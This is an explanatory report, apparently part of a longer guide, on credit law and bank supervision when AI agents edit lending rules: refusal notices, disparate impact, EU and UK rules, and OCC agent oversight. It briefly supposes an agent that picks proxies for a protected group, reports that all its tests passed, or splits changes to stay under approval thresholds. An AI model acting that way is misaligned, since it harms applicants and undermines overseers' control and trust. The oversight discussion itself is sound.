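A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), a manual for examiners. A notice of refusal must be in writing, and if it omits the specific reasons, it must state that she can ask for them within 60 days.

Under Regulation B, failure to reach a qualifying score does not count as a specific reason, so "credit score too low" would probably be inadequate even for someone whose score was low. If a single factor triggers an automatic refusal, the commentary requires the lender to name that factor. For the applicant with a 40% ratio, the factor is her debt relative to her income.

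If a lender used a credit score in deciding to refuse an applicant, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. An applicant with a score of 700 may get a letter that correctly lists the factors that kept her score at that level, even though the score did not cause the refusal. The letter has to list these factors separately from the reasons for the decision.

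The 60-day period can cause trouble for a lender that changes its rules often. If the applicant asks for the reasons for her refusal after the lender has restored version 7, the lender cannot get them from the current engine, which would approve her. Likewise, the lender could not use Han's refitted credit model to explain the refusal, because the refit had turned that refusal into a referral. The lender should therefore store the reasons in the decision record even when the letter omits them.

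Software can also test whether the stated reasons are true. For each refusal in a replay, it changes every factor named in the letter to a passing value and runs the application again. Suppose the letter names only the applicant's score. If the engine still refuses her when the score is raised from 700 to 850, the letter omits something that was enough to cause the refusal. A person should then review the case, because a letter that gives only the main reasons may legitimately omit a lesser one.

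The mistaken cap of 0.38 is a harder case. Letters that cited people's debts would name the factor the engine used, so a lender could argue that they were accurate. But they would mislead almost everyone who received them by suggesting that ordinary debts were excessive.

Regulation B excuses a faulty notice if the lender shows that the fault was an unintentional mechanical, electronic or clerical error that occurred despite reasonable procedures to prevent it. The lender must also correct the error as soon as possible. A lender that let an agent reorder rules without checking the reason table would struggle to show that its procedures were reasonable.

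The CFPB also issued two circulars on credit refusals by algorithms. In 2022 it said that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. In 2023 it said that a lender cannot choose the closest reason on a sample form if it does not reflect the real one. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should confirm the status of both circulars before citing them. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. NCLC, a consumer advocacy group that opposes the 2026 amendments to Regulation B, reports in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that they left the notice requirements unchanged.

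### Explanation rights in the EU

In the EU, the right to an explanation comes mainly from the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice has explained how this applies to credit in two judgments.

The first case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A rejected loan applicant asked SCHUFA about the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. In December 2023 the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender with a fixed minimum score of 640 probably does so, because nobody below the minimum gets a loan.

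In the second case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. An explanation of how different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but a complex formula would not. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

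The invented lender could meet this standard by telling the applicant with a ratio of 40% that she would have got the loan at 38%. It would have to calculate the 38% figure with the version of the software that refused her, because a ratio of 40% was acceptable under the old rules.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring, once the Act's duties for those systems apply. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it may help most when a person makes the final decision using a score.

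It is unclear whether Article 86 would cover a rule table written by an agent. The Act's preamble excludes systems based on rules that people alone defined. An agent wrote these rules, but the engine that applies them only compares numbers. There appears to be no ruling on this.

### A change that helps one group and hurts another

A lender can give every refused applicant the correct reason and still disadvantage one group. Suppose 7,000 of the invented lender's 10,000 monthly applicants belong to group A and 3,000 to group B.

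| | Group A | Group B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals under the old rules | 4,410 (63%) | 1,590 (53%) | 0.84 |
| Approvals under the new rules | 4,760 (68%) | 1,440 (48%) | 0.71 |

Total approvals still rise, as the manager wanted, but group A gains 350 approvals and group B loses 150. The lender can find the cause by dividing the swap set by group. Suppose group B receives 150 of the 700 new approvals and 300 of the 500 new refusals. Group B makes up 30% of applicants but would then make up 60% of the people who lose a loan, so most of the harm comes from the tighter cap on debt.

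The new ratio of 0.71 falls below the four-fifths benchmark in the hiring guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under those guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Credit law sets no such threshold, so neither the old ratio of 0.84 nor the new one is enough to determine whether the lender complied with the law.

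The benchmark can also hide large differences in refusal rates when a lender approves most people. If the lender approves 98% of group A and 90% of group B, the ratio of approval rates is 0.92, well above the benchmark. But the lender refuses 2% of group A and 10% of group B, so refusals are five times as common in group B.

A test of statistical significance asks whether chance could explain the gap. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the approval rates, $n_A$ and $n_B$ the numbers of applicants, and $p$ the overall approval rate, the usual statistic is

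$$z = \frac{p_A-p_B}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

Chance alone produces a value beyond 2 in either direction about 5% of the time. The new rules give 18.9 and the old rules 9.4, so chance doesn't explain either gap. With enough applicants, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. Over ten months and 100,000 applications, a one-percentage-point gap would give a value of about 3, although the ratio of approval rates would be about 0.98. In a single day of the 10% release, with 33 applicants, even the 20-point gap would give a value of only about 1.

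The lender may not know which group each applicant belongs to. According to CFPB procedures, lenders generally may not collect an applicant's race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgage monitoring and certain self-tests. Analysts often estimate race or ethnicity from surnames and addresses instead. Suppose an applicant's surname gives a 30% chance that she belongs to group B, and members of group B are three times as likely as members of group A to live in her area. Her odds of belonging to group B rise from 0.30/0.70 to 0.90/0.70, a probability of about 56%. Adding these probabilities over many applicants estimates the number in each group, but errors for individuals can distort the measured gap between groups.

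### Proxies and fairer alternatives

A proxy is a neutral factor that stands in for a protected characteristic. An agent can pick one without any data on race or sex. Suppose group A defaults at 3% and group B at 5%, wherever they live. The default rate is then 4.6% in an area where 80% of borrowers belong to group B, and 3.4% in an area where 20% do. An agent looking for predictors of default would find that area predicts it, although area predicts nothing within each group. Testing the factor separately in each group would show this.

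Regulation B prohibits some edits regardless of their effect on approval rates. For example, an agent might leave part-time earnings out of the income calculation because they vary from month to month. According to the CFPB manual, a lender generally may not discount or exclude part-time income.

If a rule falls more heavily on one group, the lender can look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another rule that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap. The invented lender already has a candidate in the narrower 38% cap, which keeps the 700 new approvals without the 500 new refusals. Suppose the new borrowers default at 3.5%, a figure the lender cannot yet know:

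| | Old rules | 38% cap for everyone | 38% cap for scores 620–639 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 6,000 | 6,200 | 6,700 |
| B's approval rate divided by A's | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Default rate | 3.08% | 3.06% | 3.13% |

The alternative allows 500 more loans and nearly restores the old ratio, but its default rate is 0.07 percentage points higher than the broad cap's. It also narrowly misses the manager's goal of not raising defaults. Someone has to decide whether such a small difference justifies the broader cap. An agent could generate many such alternatives in an hour, though trying that many again risks overfitting.

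### The 2026 rule on disparate impact

Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised that US credit law might forbid a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group. A lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need and that no less disparate alternative could reasonably meet that need as well. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed this "effects test" with effect from 21 July and added a statement that the Act does not provide for it. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the CFPB had not taken this position before in the nearly 50 years since the law took effect. Most of the about 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it.

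The Bureau's main argument concerns the wording of the statute. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Central to its reasoning was that the Act forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race or another protected characteristic, a phrase that describes a result, whatever the motive. The Bureau finds no language about results in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics.

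The Court also allowed such claims under a second housing provision, which covers property loans and has no phrase about results. The Bureau answers that Congress placed an exemption beside this provision for appraisers who consider factors other than race, sex and the like, and that this exemption would be pointless if neutral factors could never create liability. The credit statute's exemptions let lenders do things that might otherwise count as disparate treatment, such as asking about marital status for certain purposes, so the Bureau sees no sign in them that Congress had neutral practices in mind.

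The National Association of Consumer Advocates disagrees, arguing in its *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) that "on the basis of" supports disparate-impact claims. NCLC points out that the Supreme Court used this phrase in *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, three years before Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB replies that the Court seemed to use "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably in *Griggs*.

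A 1976 Senate report says courts may look at the effects of a lender's practices, and names *Griggs* as a guide. The Bureau accepts that the report supports its critics but gives the statutory text more weight. Critics also note that punitive damages depend partly on how intentional a violation was, which implies that some violations are unintentional. The Bureau answers that the provision may distinguish only between degrees of intent.

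The Bureau's argument from the text is serious, but the second housing provision is its weak point. That provision and the credit law forbid discrimination in similarly plain terms, and the Bureau has to discount the Supreme Court's treatment of the provision as lacking "meaningful analysis". The Court has never decided whether the credit law allows disparate-impact claims. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have assumed that it does, and two others have accepted such claims with little discussion.

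Many commenters said disparate-impact claims matter especially for AI-driven models, because intent is hard to prove. But the Bureau says such claims may burden AI developers and push lenders to balance outcomes by race. Opponents of its proposal objected that it gave no examples of lenders doing this.

### Lawsuits and the laws that remain

The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington, DC, to strike down the rule. NCLC reports that the complaint challenges the Bureau's reading of the statute, its cost-benefit analysis, its handling of comments and its acting director's authority. The plaintiffs did not seek a temporary halt. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's interpretation. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges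 have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

The CFPB controls its own examinations, and in its manual it tells examiners not to follow the disparate-impact parts of their procedures. Private applicants can still ask a judge to reject the CFPB's view. If they win, a lender may invoke the Act's protection for people who acted in good faith and in conformity with a CFPB rule. The law firm Womble Bond Dickinson, writing in Community Bankers of Michigan's *Regulatory Dispatch* (2026), considers it uncertain how this protection would apply. Most earlier cases concerned rules that prescribed or authorised particular conduct, whereas the amended Regulation B does not require a lender to adopt a 38% cap. Applicants generally have five years to sue, so a refusal in late 2026 could reach a court in 2031.

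The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims, although the US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on them. NCLC says the Act covers loans to improve or maintain a home as well as mortgages. The invented lender's 38% cap might therefore be open to a federal disparate-impact claim on a loan for a new roof but not, under the Bureau's reading, on a loan for car repairs.

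Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog that supports the federal rule, warns lenders that the rule shifts much of their disparate-impact risk to state law. New Jersey recently adopted rules stating expressly that disparate-impact claims apply to lending, housing and employment. The blog also names Massachusetts, California, New York and Illinois as states where officials may pursue such claims. A lender that operates in several states would need either different rules for each state or one set that satisfies the strictest.

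In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its automated underwriting for disparate impact. One input was the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. No court ruled on these allegations. An agent could easily propose a similar input, because college default rates are public, plausibly predict repayment and are not explicitly based on race.

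### Whose intent counts

The 2026 rule still forbids disparate treatment. Under the new commentary, this includes using a neutral factor that functions as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on protected grounds. The rule does not specify whose intention counts when an AI agent chose the factor.

Suppose the agent adds a rule about how long applicants have lived at their address, and the rule refuses many more people in group B. If the manager had asked for a way to lend less to group B, the lender would be just as liable as if an employee had written the rule. Intent would be harder to assign if nobody had asked for this but the agent's logs showed that it chose the factor because of its link to group B. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor influences an unbiased decision-maker. But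 that supervisor was a person acting for the employer, and no decision appears to extend this reasoning to software.

The most common case would probably be an agent that picks the factor because it predicts default, with no reference to any group. Staff then see a gap in the group comparison and release the change anyway. In a 1979 sex discrimination case, the Supreme Court said that intent means acting "because of" an effect, not merely "in spite of" it, so knowing about the gap is probably not enough to show intent. But if staff rejected an equally good rule with a smaller gap and recorded no reason, an applicant could use this as evidence of intent. The word "applied" in the commentary also suggests that a lender could form the intent after the agent had designed the rule.

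An applicant might also quote the CFPB against a lender that avoided checking. The CFPB says, when discussing punitive damages, that reckless disregard for the law is a form of intentional behaviour. This would support a claim only indirectly, because ignoring a legal risk differs from aiming to disadvantage a group.

A lender that does check has little official guidance. Several commenters asked the Bureau to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' demographics, and the Bureau declined to add this to the rule. It also objects to lenders changing their policies to balance outcomes by race. It seems safest to compare neutral rules before release, choose one for business reasons that are recorded, and never let the engine use group membership. A named person should approve each new factor and state why the lender needs it, so that a court does not have to infer the lender's purpose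 from an agent's logs.

### Evidence of bias in language models

Research on bias in language models offers only indirect evidence about agents that edit credit rules. In a 2024 study, Bowen, Price and colleagues gave models real mortgage applications and varied only the applicant's stated race and credit score. At a score of 640, one leading model recommended approving about 95% of white applicants and fewer than 80% of otherwise identical Black applicants. Telling the model to avoid bias largely removed the gap in approvals.

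The direction of bias can differ between models and tasks. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 70 kinds of decision, including loans. When the prompts stated people's characteristics, the model tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour older people. A lender therefore cannot assume it knows which group an untested model would harm.

Studies of generated code come closer to what an agent does when it edits rules. Huang and colleagues asked five models to write programs for tasks such as judging employability. They ran each program on pairs of people who differed in only one characteristic, and found that 13% to 49% of the programs treated people differently by gender. General instructions to avoid bias helped little. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the results of the failed tests, the share of its programs with any measured bias fell from about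 60% to 5%.

Much newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The experiments also changed protected characteristics directly, so a program that relied on a neutral proxy could pass every one of these tests. No one appears to have published how often current agents add proxies to credit rules. A lender could measure this for its own agent by building artificial loan records in which area predicts default only because of who lives there, then counting how often the agent proposes a rule based on area.

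## What supervisors require when lending software changes

Bank supervisors are agencies that examine how a bank controls its models and software, and they can order it to correct problems. Credit law, by contrast, protects the individual applicant. Some of what supervisors publish is binding. The rest is guidance, which describes practices the agency considers sound, and departing from it is not in itself illegal. The US relies mostly on guidance for AI agents, while the EU has more binding rules on software changes.

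| | Binding rules | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| United States | consumer credit law, the ban on unsafe or unsound banking practices | model risk guidance (April 2026), the OCC's framework for examiners (November 2026) |
| European Union | Digital Operational Resilience Act, capital rules, AI Act duties for credit scoring from December 2027 | European Banking Authority guidelines on granting loans |
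| United Kingdom | Consumer Duty, accountability rules for senior managers | Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles |

### Scores and rules under the April 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk management, which is how a bank develops, independently validates, monitors and governs its quantitative models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This definition excludes simple arithmetic, as well as fixed rules with no such theory behind their design or use. The agencies also left generative and agentic AI out of the new guidance because it is "novel and rapidly evolving".

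A bank therefore has to classify the agent separately from what it edits. The guidance does not cover the agent, but it does cover a credit score, even one an agent has refitted, because the score estimates the chance of default by statistical methods. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* reports that validation should generally come before first use, with exceptions for urgent needs if the bank has other controls. A bank that follows the guidance would validate the refitted score as if an analyst had produced it, but would find no advice on judging the agent.

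Rules are harder to classify. A rule that refuses applicants under 18 has no statistical theory behind it, so it is clearly excluded. The invented lender's debt-to-income ratio is simple arithmetic, and comparing it with 43% is a fixed rule. If a committee member had picked the new cap of 38% because it seemed prudent, the rule would probably be excluded too. But if the agent chose 38% by studying past defaults, the rule has a statistical basis and the exclusion may not apply. Even then, the rule may not meet the definition of a model, because it produces a decision instead of an estimate. The agencies do not appear to have addressed this case.

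The guidance more clearly covers the minimum score, because it applies to the use of models as well as their development, and lowering the score from 640 to 620 changes how the lender uses a model. It would make sense to test the minimum score and the cap in the same way, because a wrong cap harms applicants whether or not it is part of a model.

None of this guidance is enforceable. The OCC says that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", and expects the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A regulation governing the OCC also prevents its examiners from issuing a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that a bank has to resolve, merely for departing from guidance, though they may still cite guidance as an example of sound practice. Protiviti (2026), a consultancy, notes that supervisors can still act where a bank has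 deficiencies. An examiner who objected to an agent's work would therefore need grounds beyond a departure from guidance, such as a breach of credit law or an unsafe practice.

### Whether the exclusion left a gap

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that, although the 2011 guidance suited language models badly, the agencies should not have removed it without replacing it. Under the old guidance, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. When several agents work in sequence, each one's output becomes the next one's input, and an error can spread without anyone being clearly responsible for it. At the invented lender, this could happen if one agent chose the cut-offs and another edited the table.

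The agencies had partly anticipated the objection. Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, quotes their statement that a bank's existing risk management and governance should guide its controls for any tool the guidance omits. Banks therefore cannot treat the exclusion as permission to do nothing, but the critics still have a point because the statement does not describe adequate control of an agent.

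The second article also argues that validating such tools before deployment is "nearly impossible", because their behaviour keeps changing. This matters less for lending software than for a chatbot, because a rule table edited by an agent stays the same until someone changes it again. A bank can therefore test the table by ordinary methods without validating the agent. But banks lack a standard for the agent itself, such as how often it may misread an instruction before the bank should stop using it.

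Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is less worried. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), he argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

In April, the agencies promised to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by the end of November. The FDIC did issue a separate request about its technology examinations. In it, the FDIC asks how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption of technology from controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. That question applies directly to a limited live release of an agent's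 rules. But such requests only gather opinions, so neither would give banks a standard to follow.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with its *Super Intelligence* framework. It mainly covers generative and agentic systems, and the April guidance still applies to other models. The framework has 16 components, grouped into six pillars. The right-hand column below illustrates how each might apply to the invented lender and does not come from the OCC.

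| Pillar | What an examiner considers | At the invented lender |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | what the agent may do | edit two cells in the personal loan table |
| Risk | the consequences of a wrong output or action | 1,200 changed decisions a month |
| Control | safeguards against wrong or unauthorised actions | a separate login, a list of editable fields, approval gates |
| Oversight | who monitors the agent and who is accountable | a named credit policy owner |
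| Resilience | how the bank detects, contains and repairs failures | stop conditions and a rehearsed return to version 7 |
| Assurance | evidence that the controls keep working | planted errors, change records, audits |

The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology. It gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. An agent that changes one number in a rule table is a similar case, because a trivial edit can have serious consequences.

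Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that a bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change. So the hypothetical lender might repeat its assessment if it let the agent edit the reason table as well as the two cut-offs.

The framework is not binding, and Greenberg Traurig reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Law firms still advise banks to prepare for its questions, and ignoring that advice would be unwise because examiners will have the document at hand.

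The framework applies to national banks, federal savings associations, and federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), and their umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers in September 2026. A nonbank lender may have neither a federal nor a state bank examiner, though consumer credit law still applies to it.

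### Which tier an editing agent belongs in

The OCC also offers examiners four illustrative risk tiers. Steptoe lists seven factors for choosing among them: the consequence of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how well the bank can explain its output, and where the system came from. The OCC does not give a scoring formula or prescribe fixed controls for each tier.

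Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 4, the lowest, as covering systems under human control that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 is for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. Legal 500 reports that the OCC puts real-time credit decisions in Tier 1, and AI-assisted underwriting and messages that agents send to customers in Tier 2.

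The examples law firms have reported do not include an agent that edits credit software, so its tier has to be inferred. An agent that drafts changes for people to approve resembles AI-assisted underwriting, which suggests Tier 2. But an edited cut-off affects every later applicant, whereas an underwriting assistant influences one loan at a time. If the agent can put its own edits into production, it controls real-time credit decisions even though it never processes an application, so Tier 1 seems the better inference.

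The choice is harder because the lender can restore version 7 quickly but cannot undo the months that a refused applicant spent paying for a more expensive loan. An assessment of the software alone would make the agent look safer than it is.

Steptoe points out that changing an agent's authority can change its risk even if the underlying model stays the same. Suppose the invented lender starts with an agent that only proposes changes, then lets it move the minimum score by up to 5 points without asking. The agent's model and instructions are the same, but by this inference it has moved from Tier 2 to Tier 1.

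### Human oversight, testing and audit

The OCC distinguishes a person who approves an action before it happens ("human in the loop") from one who watches a system and can intervene ("human on the loop"). The invented lender's approval gates put a human in the loop. Its monthly review of 5-point changes hardly counts as having a human on the loop, because the engine could decide 10,000 applications before the policy owner looked. For her to be able to intervene in practice, the lender would have to alert her to each change and let her reverse it the same day.

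In either role, the person needs enough expertise, information, authority and time to reject or stop the action. National Law Review reports that an approval that is little more than a button click will not necessarily count as meaningful oversight. If a validator had 10.5 minutes for each proposal, an examiner could reasonably ask how much the validator was able to check.

How a system should be tested and audited also depends on the consequences of its use. Greenberg Traurig lists adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail, and "LLM-as-a-judge" testing, in which one language model grades another. Using a model as the judge needs care with credit rules, because it may make the same mistakes as the agent. Uses that are consequential, highly autonomous or quick to change may also warrant more frequent audits, and an agent that edits credit rules every week could be all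 three.

Morrison Foerster reports that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Wells Fargo's fee error is the kind of event that does not show up in averages.

The OCC holds some large banks to firmer standards, which set separate roles for front-line units, independent risk managers and internal auditors. The OCC calls these standards guidelines, but they are part of its regulations, and it can require a bank that falls short to submit a plan for meeting them and follow it. At a bank covered by the standards, the unit that runs the agent could not also be the one that independently checks it.

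### What examiners asked in 2026

The framework followed months of private questioning. In June, Reuters reported (via CNA) that examiners were asking who had authority to shut down an AI system, how vendors and their subcontractors met the bank's standards, and whether the bank could leave a vendor after a safety breach. One source said AI came up in every bank examination. Another concern was that a tool might infer data it had no permission to see.

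By October examiners had shifted to asking about agents, mainly in cybersecurity. They wanted to know what limits banks placed on agents, how banks monitored and approved their actions, and whether banks could trace their decisions, according to the Reuters story in Khaleej Times. They asked smaller banks as well as large ones. In the euro area, supervisors were asking banks to map their AI and its suppliers, and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Significant gaps remained at some firms.

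These accounts rest on unnamed sources. They show what supervisors wanted to learn but give no evidence that an examiner has yet reviewed an agent's edit to a credit rule.

It is also uncertain how hard examiners would push a bank to fix a problem. FedScoop reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the agencies to rescind policy changes that curb examiners' enforcement powers. If a mistaken cap led a large bank to refuse 500 good applicants a month, the bank would lose little money, so an examiner concerned mainly with its financial safety might have little reason to act. Consumer law would probably matter more because it addresses the harm to applicants.

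### When a change makes an EU lender a provider

The EU's AI Act is binding. It classifies credit scoring, but not financial fraud detection, as high-risk. The duties for high-risk credit systems start on 2 December 2027.

Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and then supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A provider has to document the system, manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, and check that it meets the Act's requirements. For credit systems, the provider can do this check itself. A lender that buys a scoring system is a deployer and has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and monitoring the system. The lender also has to assess the system's likely effect on people's fundamental rights before first use and update that assessment when the facts change.

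A deployer becomes the provider if it makes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original provider did not plan for in its assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Suppose the invented lender operated in the EU and bought its scores from a vendor whose instructions let each customer choose a minimum score. Lowering the minimum from 640 to 620 would be ordinary use. But if the agent refitted the vendor's model on the lender's own loans without the vendor having planned for it, the refit could affect the model's accuracy and the quality of its training data, and the lender would probably become the provider. It would then have to document and assess a model whose original design it might know little about, although the Act generally requires the first provider to help.

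A lender can also become a provider by using a system for a new purpose. Suppose the agent finds that a score built to predict who will answer an advertisement also predicts default, and adds it to the refusal rules. The score was not high-risk when the lender used it to decide who should get letters, but using it to assess creditworthiness is high-risk. Staff might approve the change without realising that it gives the lender a provider's duties. The change form could include fields for each new input's source and the purpose its maker intended.

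A lender that built its own system is already the provider under the Act and must repeat its assessment after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider defined and documented in its first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A lender that wants an agent to refit its score every month should therefore describe the permitted refits in advance and assess the whole range. This resembles the pre-approved ranges for cut-offs, except that a refit outside the range could have legal consequences.

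The Act applies to most systems already in use before the start date only after a significant change in their design, which its preamble treats as roughly equivalent to a substantial modification. A lender could use a scoring model from 2026 for years without the new duties, until an agent redesigned it. Someone should check for such a change before release, because restoring the old model afterwards might not settle whether the duties had begun.

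The European Banking Authority's guidelines on granting loans apply in the meantime. Under them, banks should understand their automated credit models, including the models' assumptions and limits, and be able to trace inputs and outputs. Banks must make every effort to comply with such guidelines, so the guidelines are weaker than a regulation but harder to disregard than the OCC's framework.

### EU rules on software changes and capital models

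The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers ordinary software as well as AI. It requires banks to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify changes to their technology in a controlled way. Detailed rules under the Act require the functions that approve a change to be independent of those that request and implement it. The bank must also document the purpose and scope of each change and prepare a way to abandon or reverse it.

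At the invented lender, neither the manager who asked for more approvals nor the team that runs the agent could approve the new cut-offs. Having a second agent approve them under its own login would probably not satisfy the rule if the same team ran both agents, because the rule concerns the independence of functions within the bank. This is an inference from the rule's wording, which does not mention AI agents.

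In an emergency, a bank may also use a faster procedure with adequate safeguards, but the rules require it to document, assess and approve the change afterwards. A bank could use this procedure to return to version 7 after a bad release. Test systems should normally hold only anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised customer data, so masking the agent's data may be a legal requirement as well as good practice.

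It is unclear whether changing a cut-off in a table that business staff can edit counts as a change to technology. The new number alters what the software does, though a bank might call it a change of credit policy. An agent that edits the underlying files is plainly changing software. Banks can avoid the question by treating every edit to live decision logic as a change under DORA. Small edits can still go through a quicker procedure, because the Act lets banks scale their controls to risk. Smaller institutions may qualify for a simplified regime, and some consumer lenders that are not banks are outside the Act.

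Separate rules apply when a bank uses its own models to calculate how much capital it must hold against losses. The bank must also use its internal ratings in lending decisions, so when an agent refits a score, the bank's required capital may change. The bank must get supervisors' approval before it uses a material change to these models, and must notify them of other changes.

Under the EU's 2014 standards for these changes, which the European Banking Authority has since moved to revise, what a bank must do depends partly on how the change affects risk-weighted exposures, which are loan amounts adjusted for risk. A change needs approval if it lowers the exposures covered by the rating system by at least 15%, and advance notification if it lowers them by at least 5%. For example, if a rating system covers €2 billion of risk-weighted exposures and an agent's refit would lower them by 16%,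 or €320 million, the bank needs approval first. At a minimum capital ratio of 8%, that refit would let the bank hold about €26 million less capital. An 8% reduction in exposures would need only advance notification. Some changes of method need approval whatever their effect.

The standards forbid banks from splitting one material change into several smaller ones. Without this rule, an agent could lower the exposures by 4% four times and stay below both thresholds each time, even though the total reduction would be about 15%. The invented lender's cumulative limit on its minimum score solves the same problem.

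An edit to the debt-to-income cap usually wouldn't change the rating model, but it could change which kinds of borrower the bank accepts. A model fitted to the old borrowers may then estimate risk badly for the new ones. The staff who maintain the capital model therefore need to know about changes to lending rules, even when those changes don't need a supervisor's approval.

### UK rules

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks, has applied five principles for managing model risk since May 2024. They cover identifying models and ranking their risk, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the harm from weak models. They apply to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The principles are expectations rather than rules, but the PRA considers them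 when it assesses a bank.

UK and US guidance treat rule-based methods differently. The PRA says that if these methods are complex and materially affect business decisions, banks should consider applying the relevant parts of their model risk process, even if the methods are not models. A single cap of 38% is not complex, but a table with hundreds of interacting rows could be. A UK bank would therefore have more reason than a US bank to validate an agent's changes to such a table.

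The PRA expects each bank to give a senior manager overall responsibility for model risk. UK law lets regulators act against a senior manager if the firm broke a requirement in that manager's area and the manager had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. When senior managers delegate, they must choose an appropriate person and supervise the work. An AI agent cannot be a senior manager, so a manager who lets an agent edit cut-offs remains answerable for how the bank controls the agent.

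In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new system built by a sister company, Sabis, and many of them could not use their accounts properly. UK regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the PRA fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed its arrangement with Sabis adequately, and that he had relied on Sabis's assurances that it was ready without challenging them enough. A manager who accepts an AI agent's report that every test passed could similarly be asked whether they had challenged it enough.

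The Consumer Duty, set by the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, is also binding. It requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to monitor outcomes, including differences between groups of customers. The Duty does not entitle anyone to a loan, so a deliberate 38% cap would not breach it just because some applicants were refused. But if the lender applied the cap to everyone by mistake after its replay had shown 500 refusals that the committee never wanted, it would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

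A cap that is too loose would probably be a clearer breach, because separate UK rules require a lender to make a reasonable assessment of whether a borrower can afford a loan. In an engine that stores ratios as fractions, the mistaken cap of 38 instead of 0.38 would leave the lender without a real check on debt, unless another rule provided one.

### When a vendor changes the software

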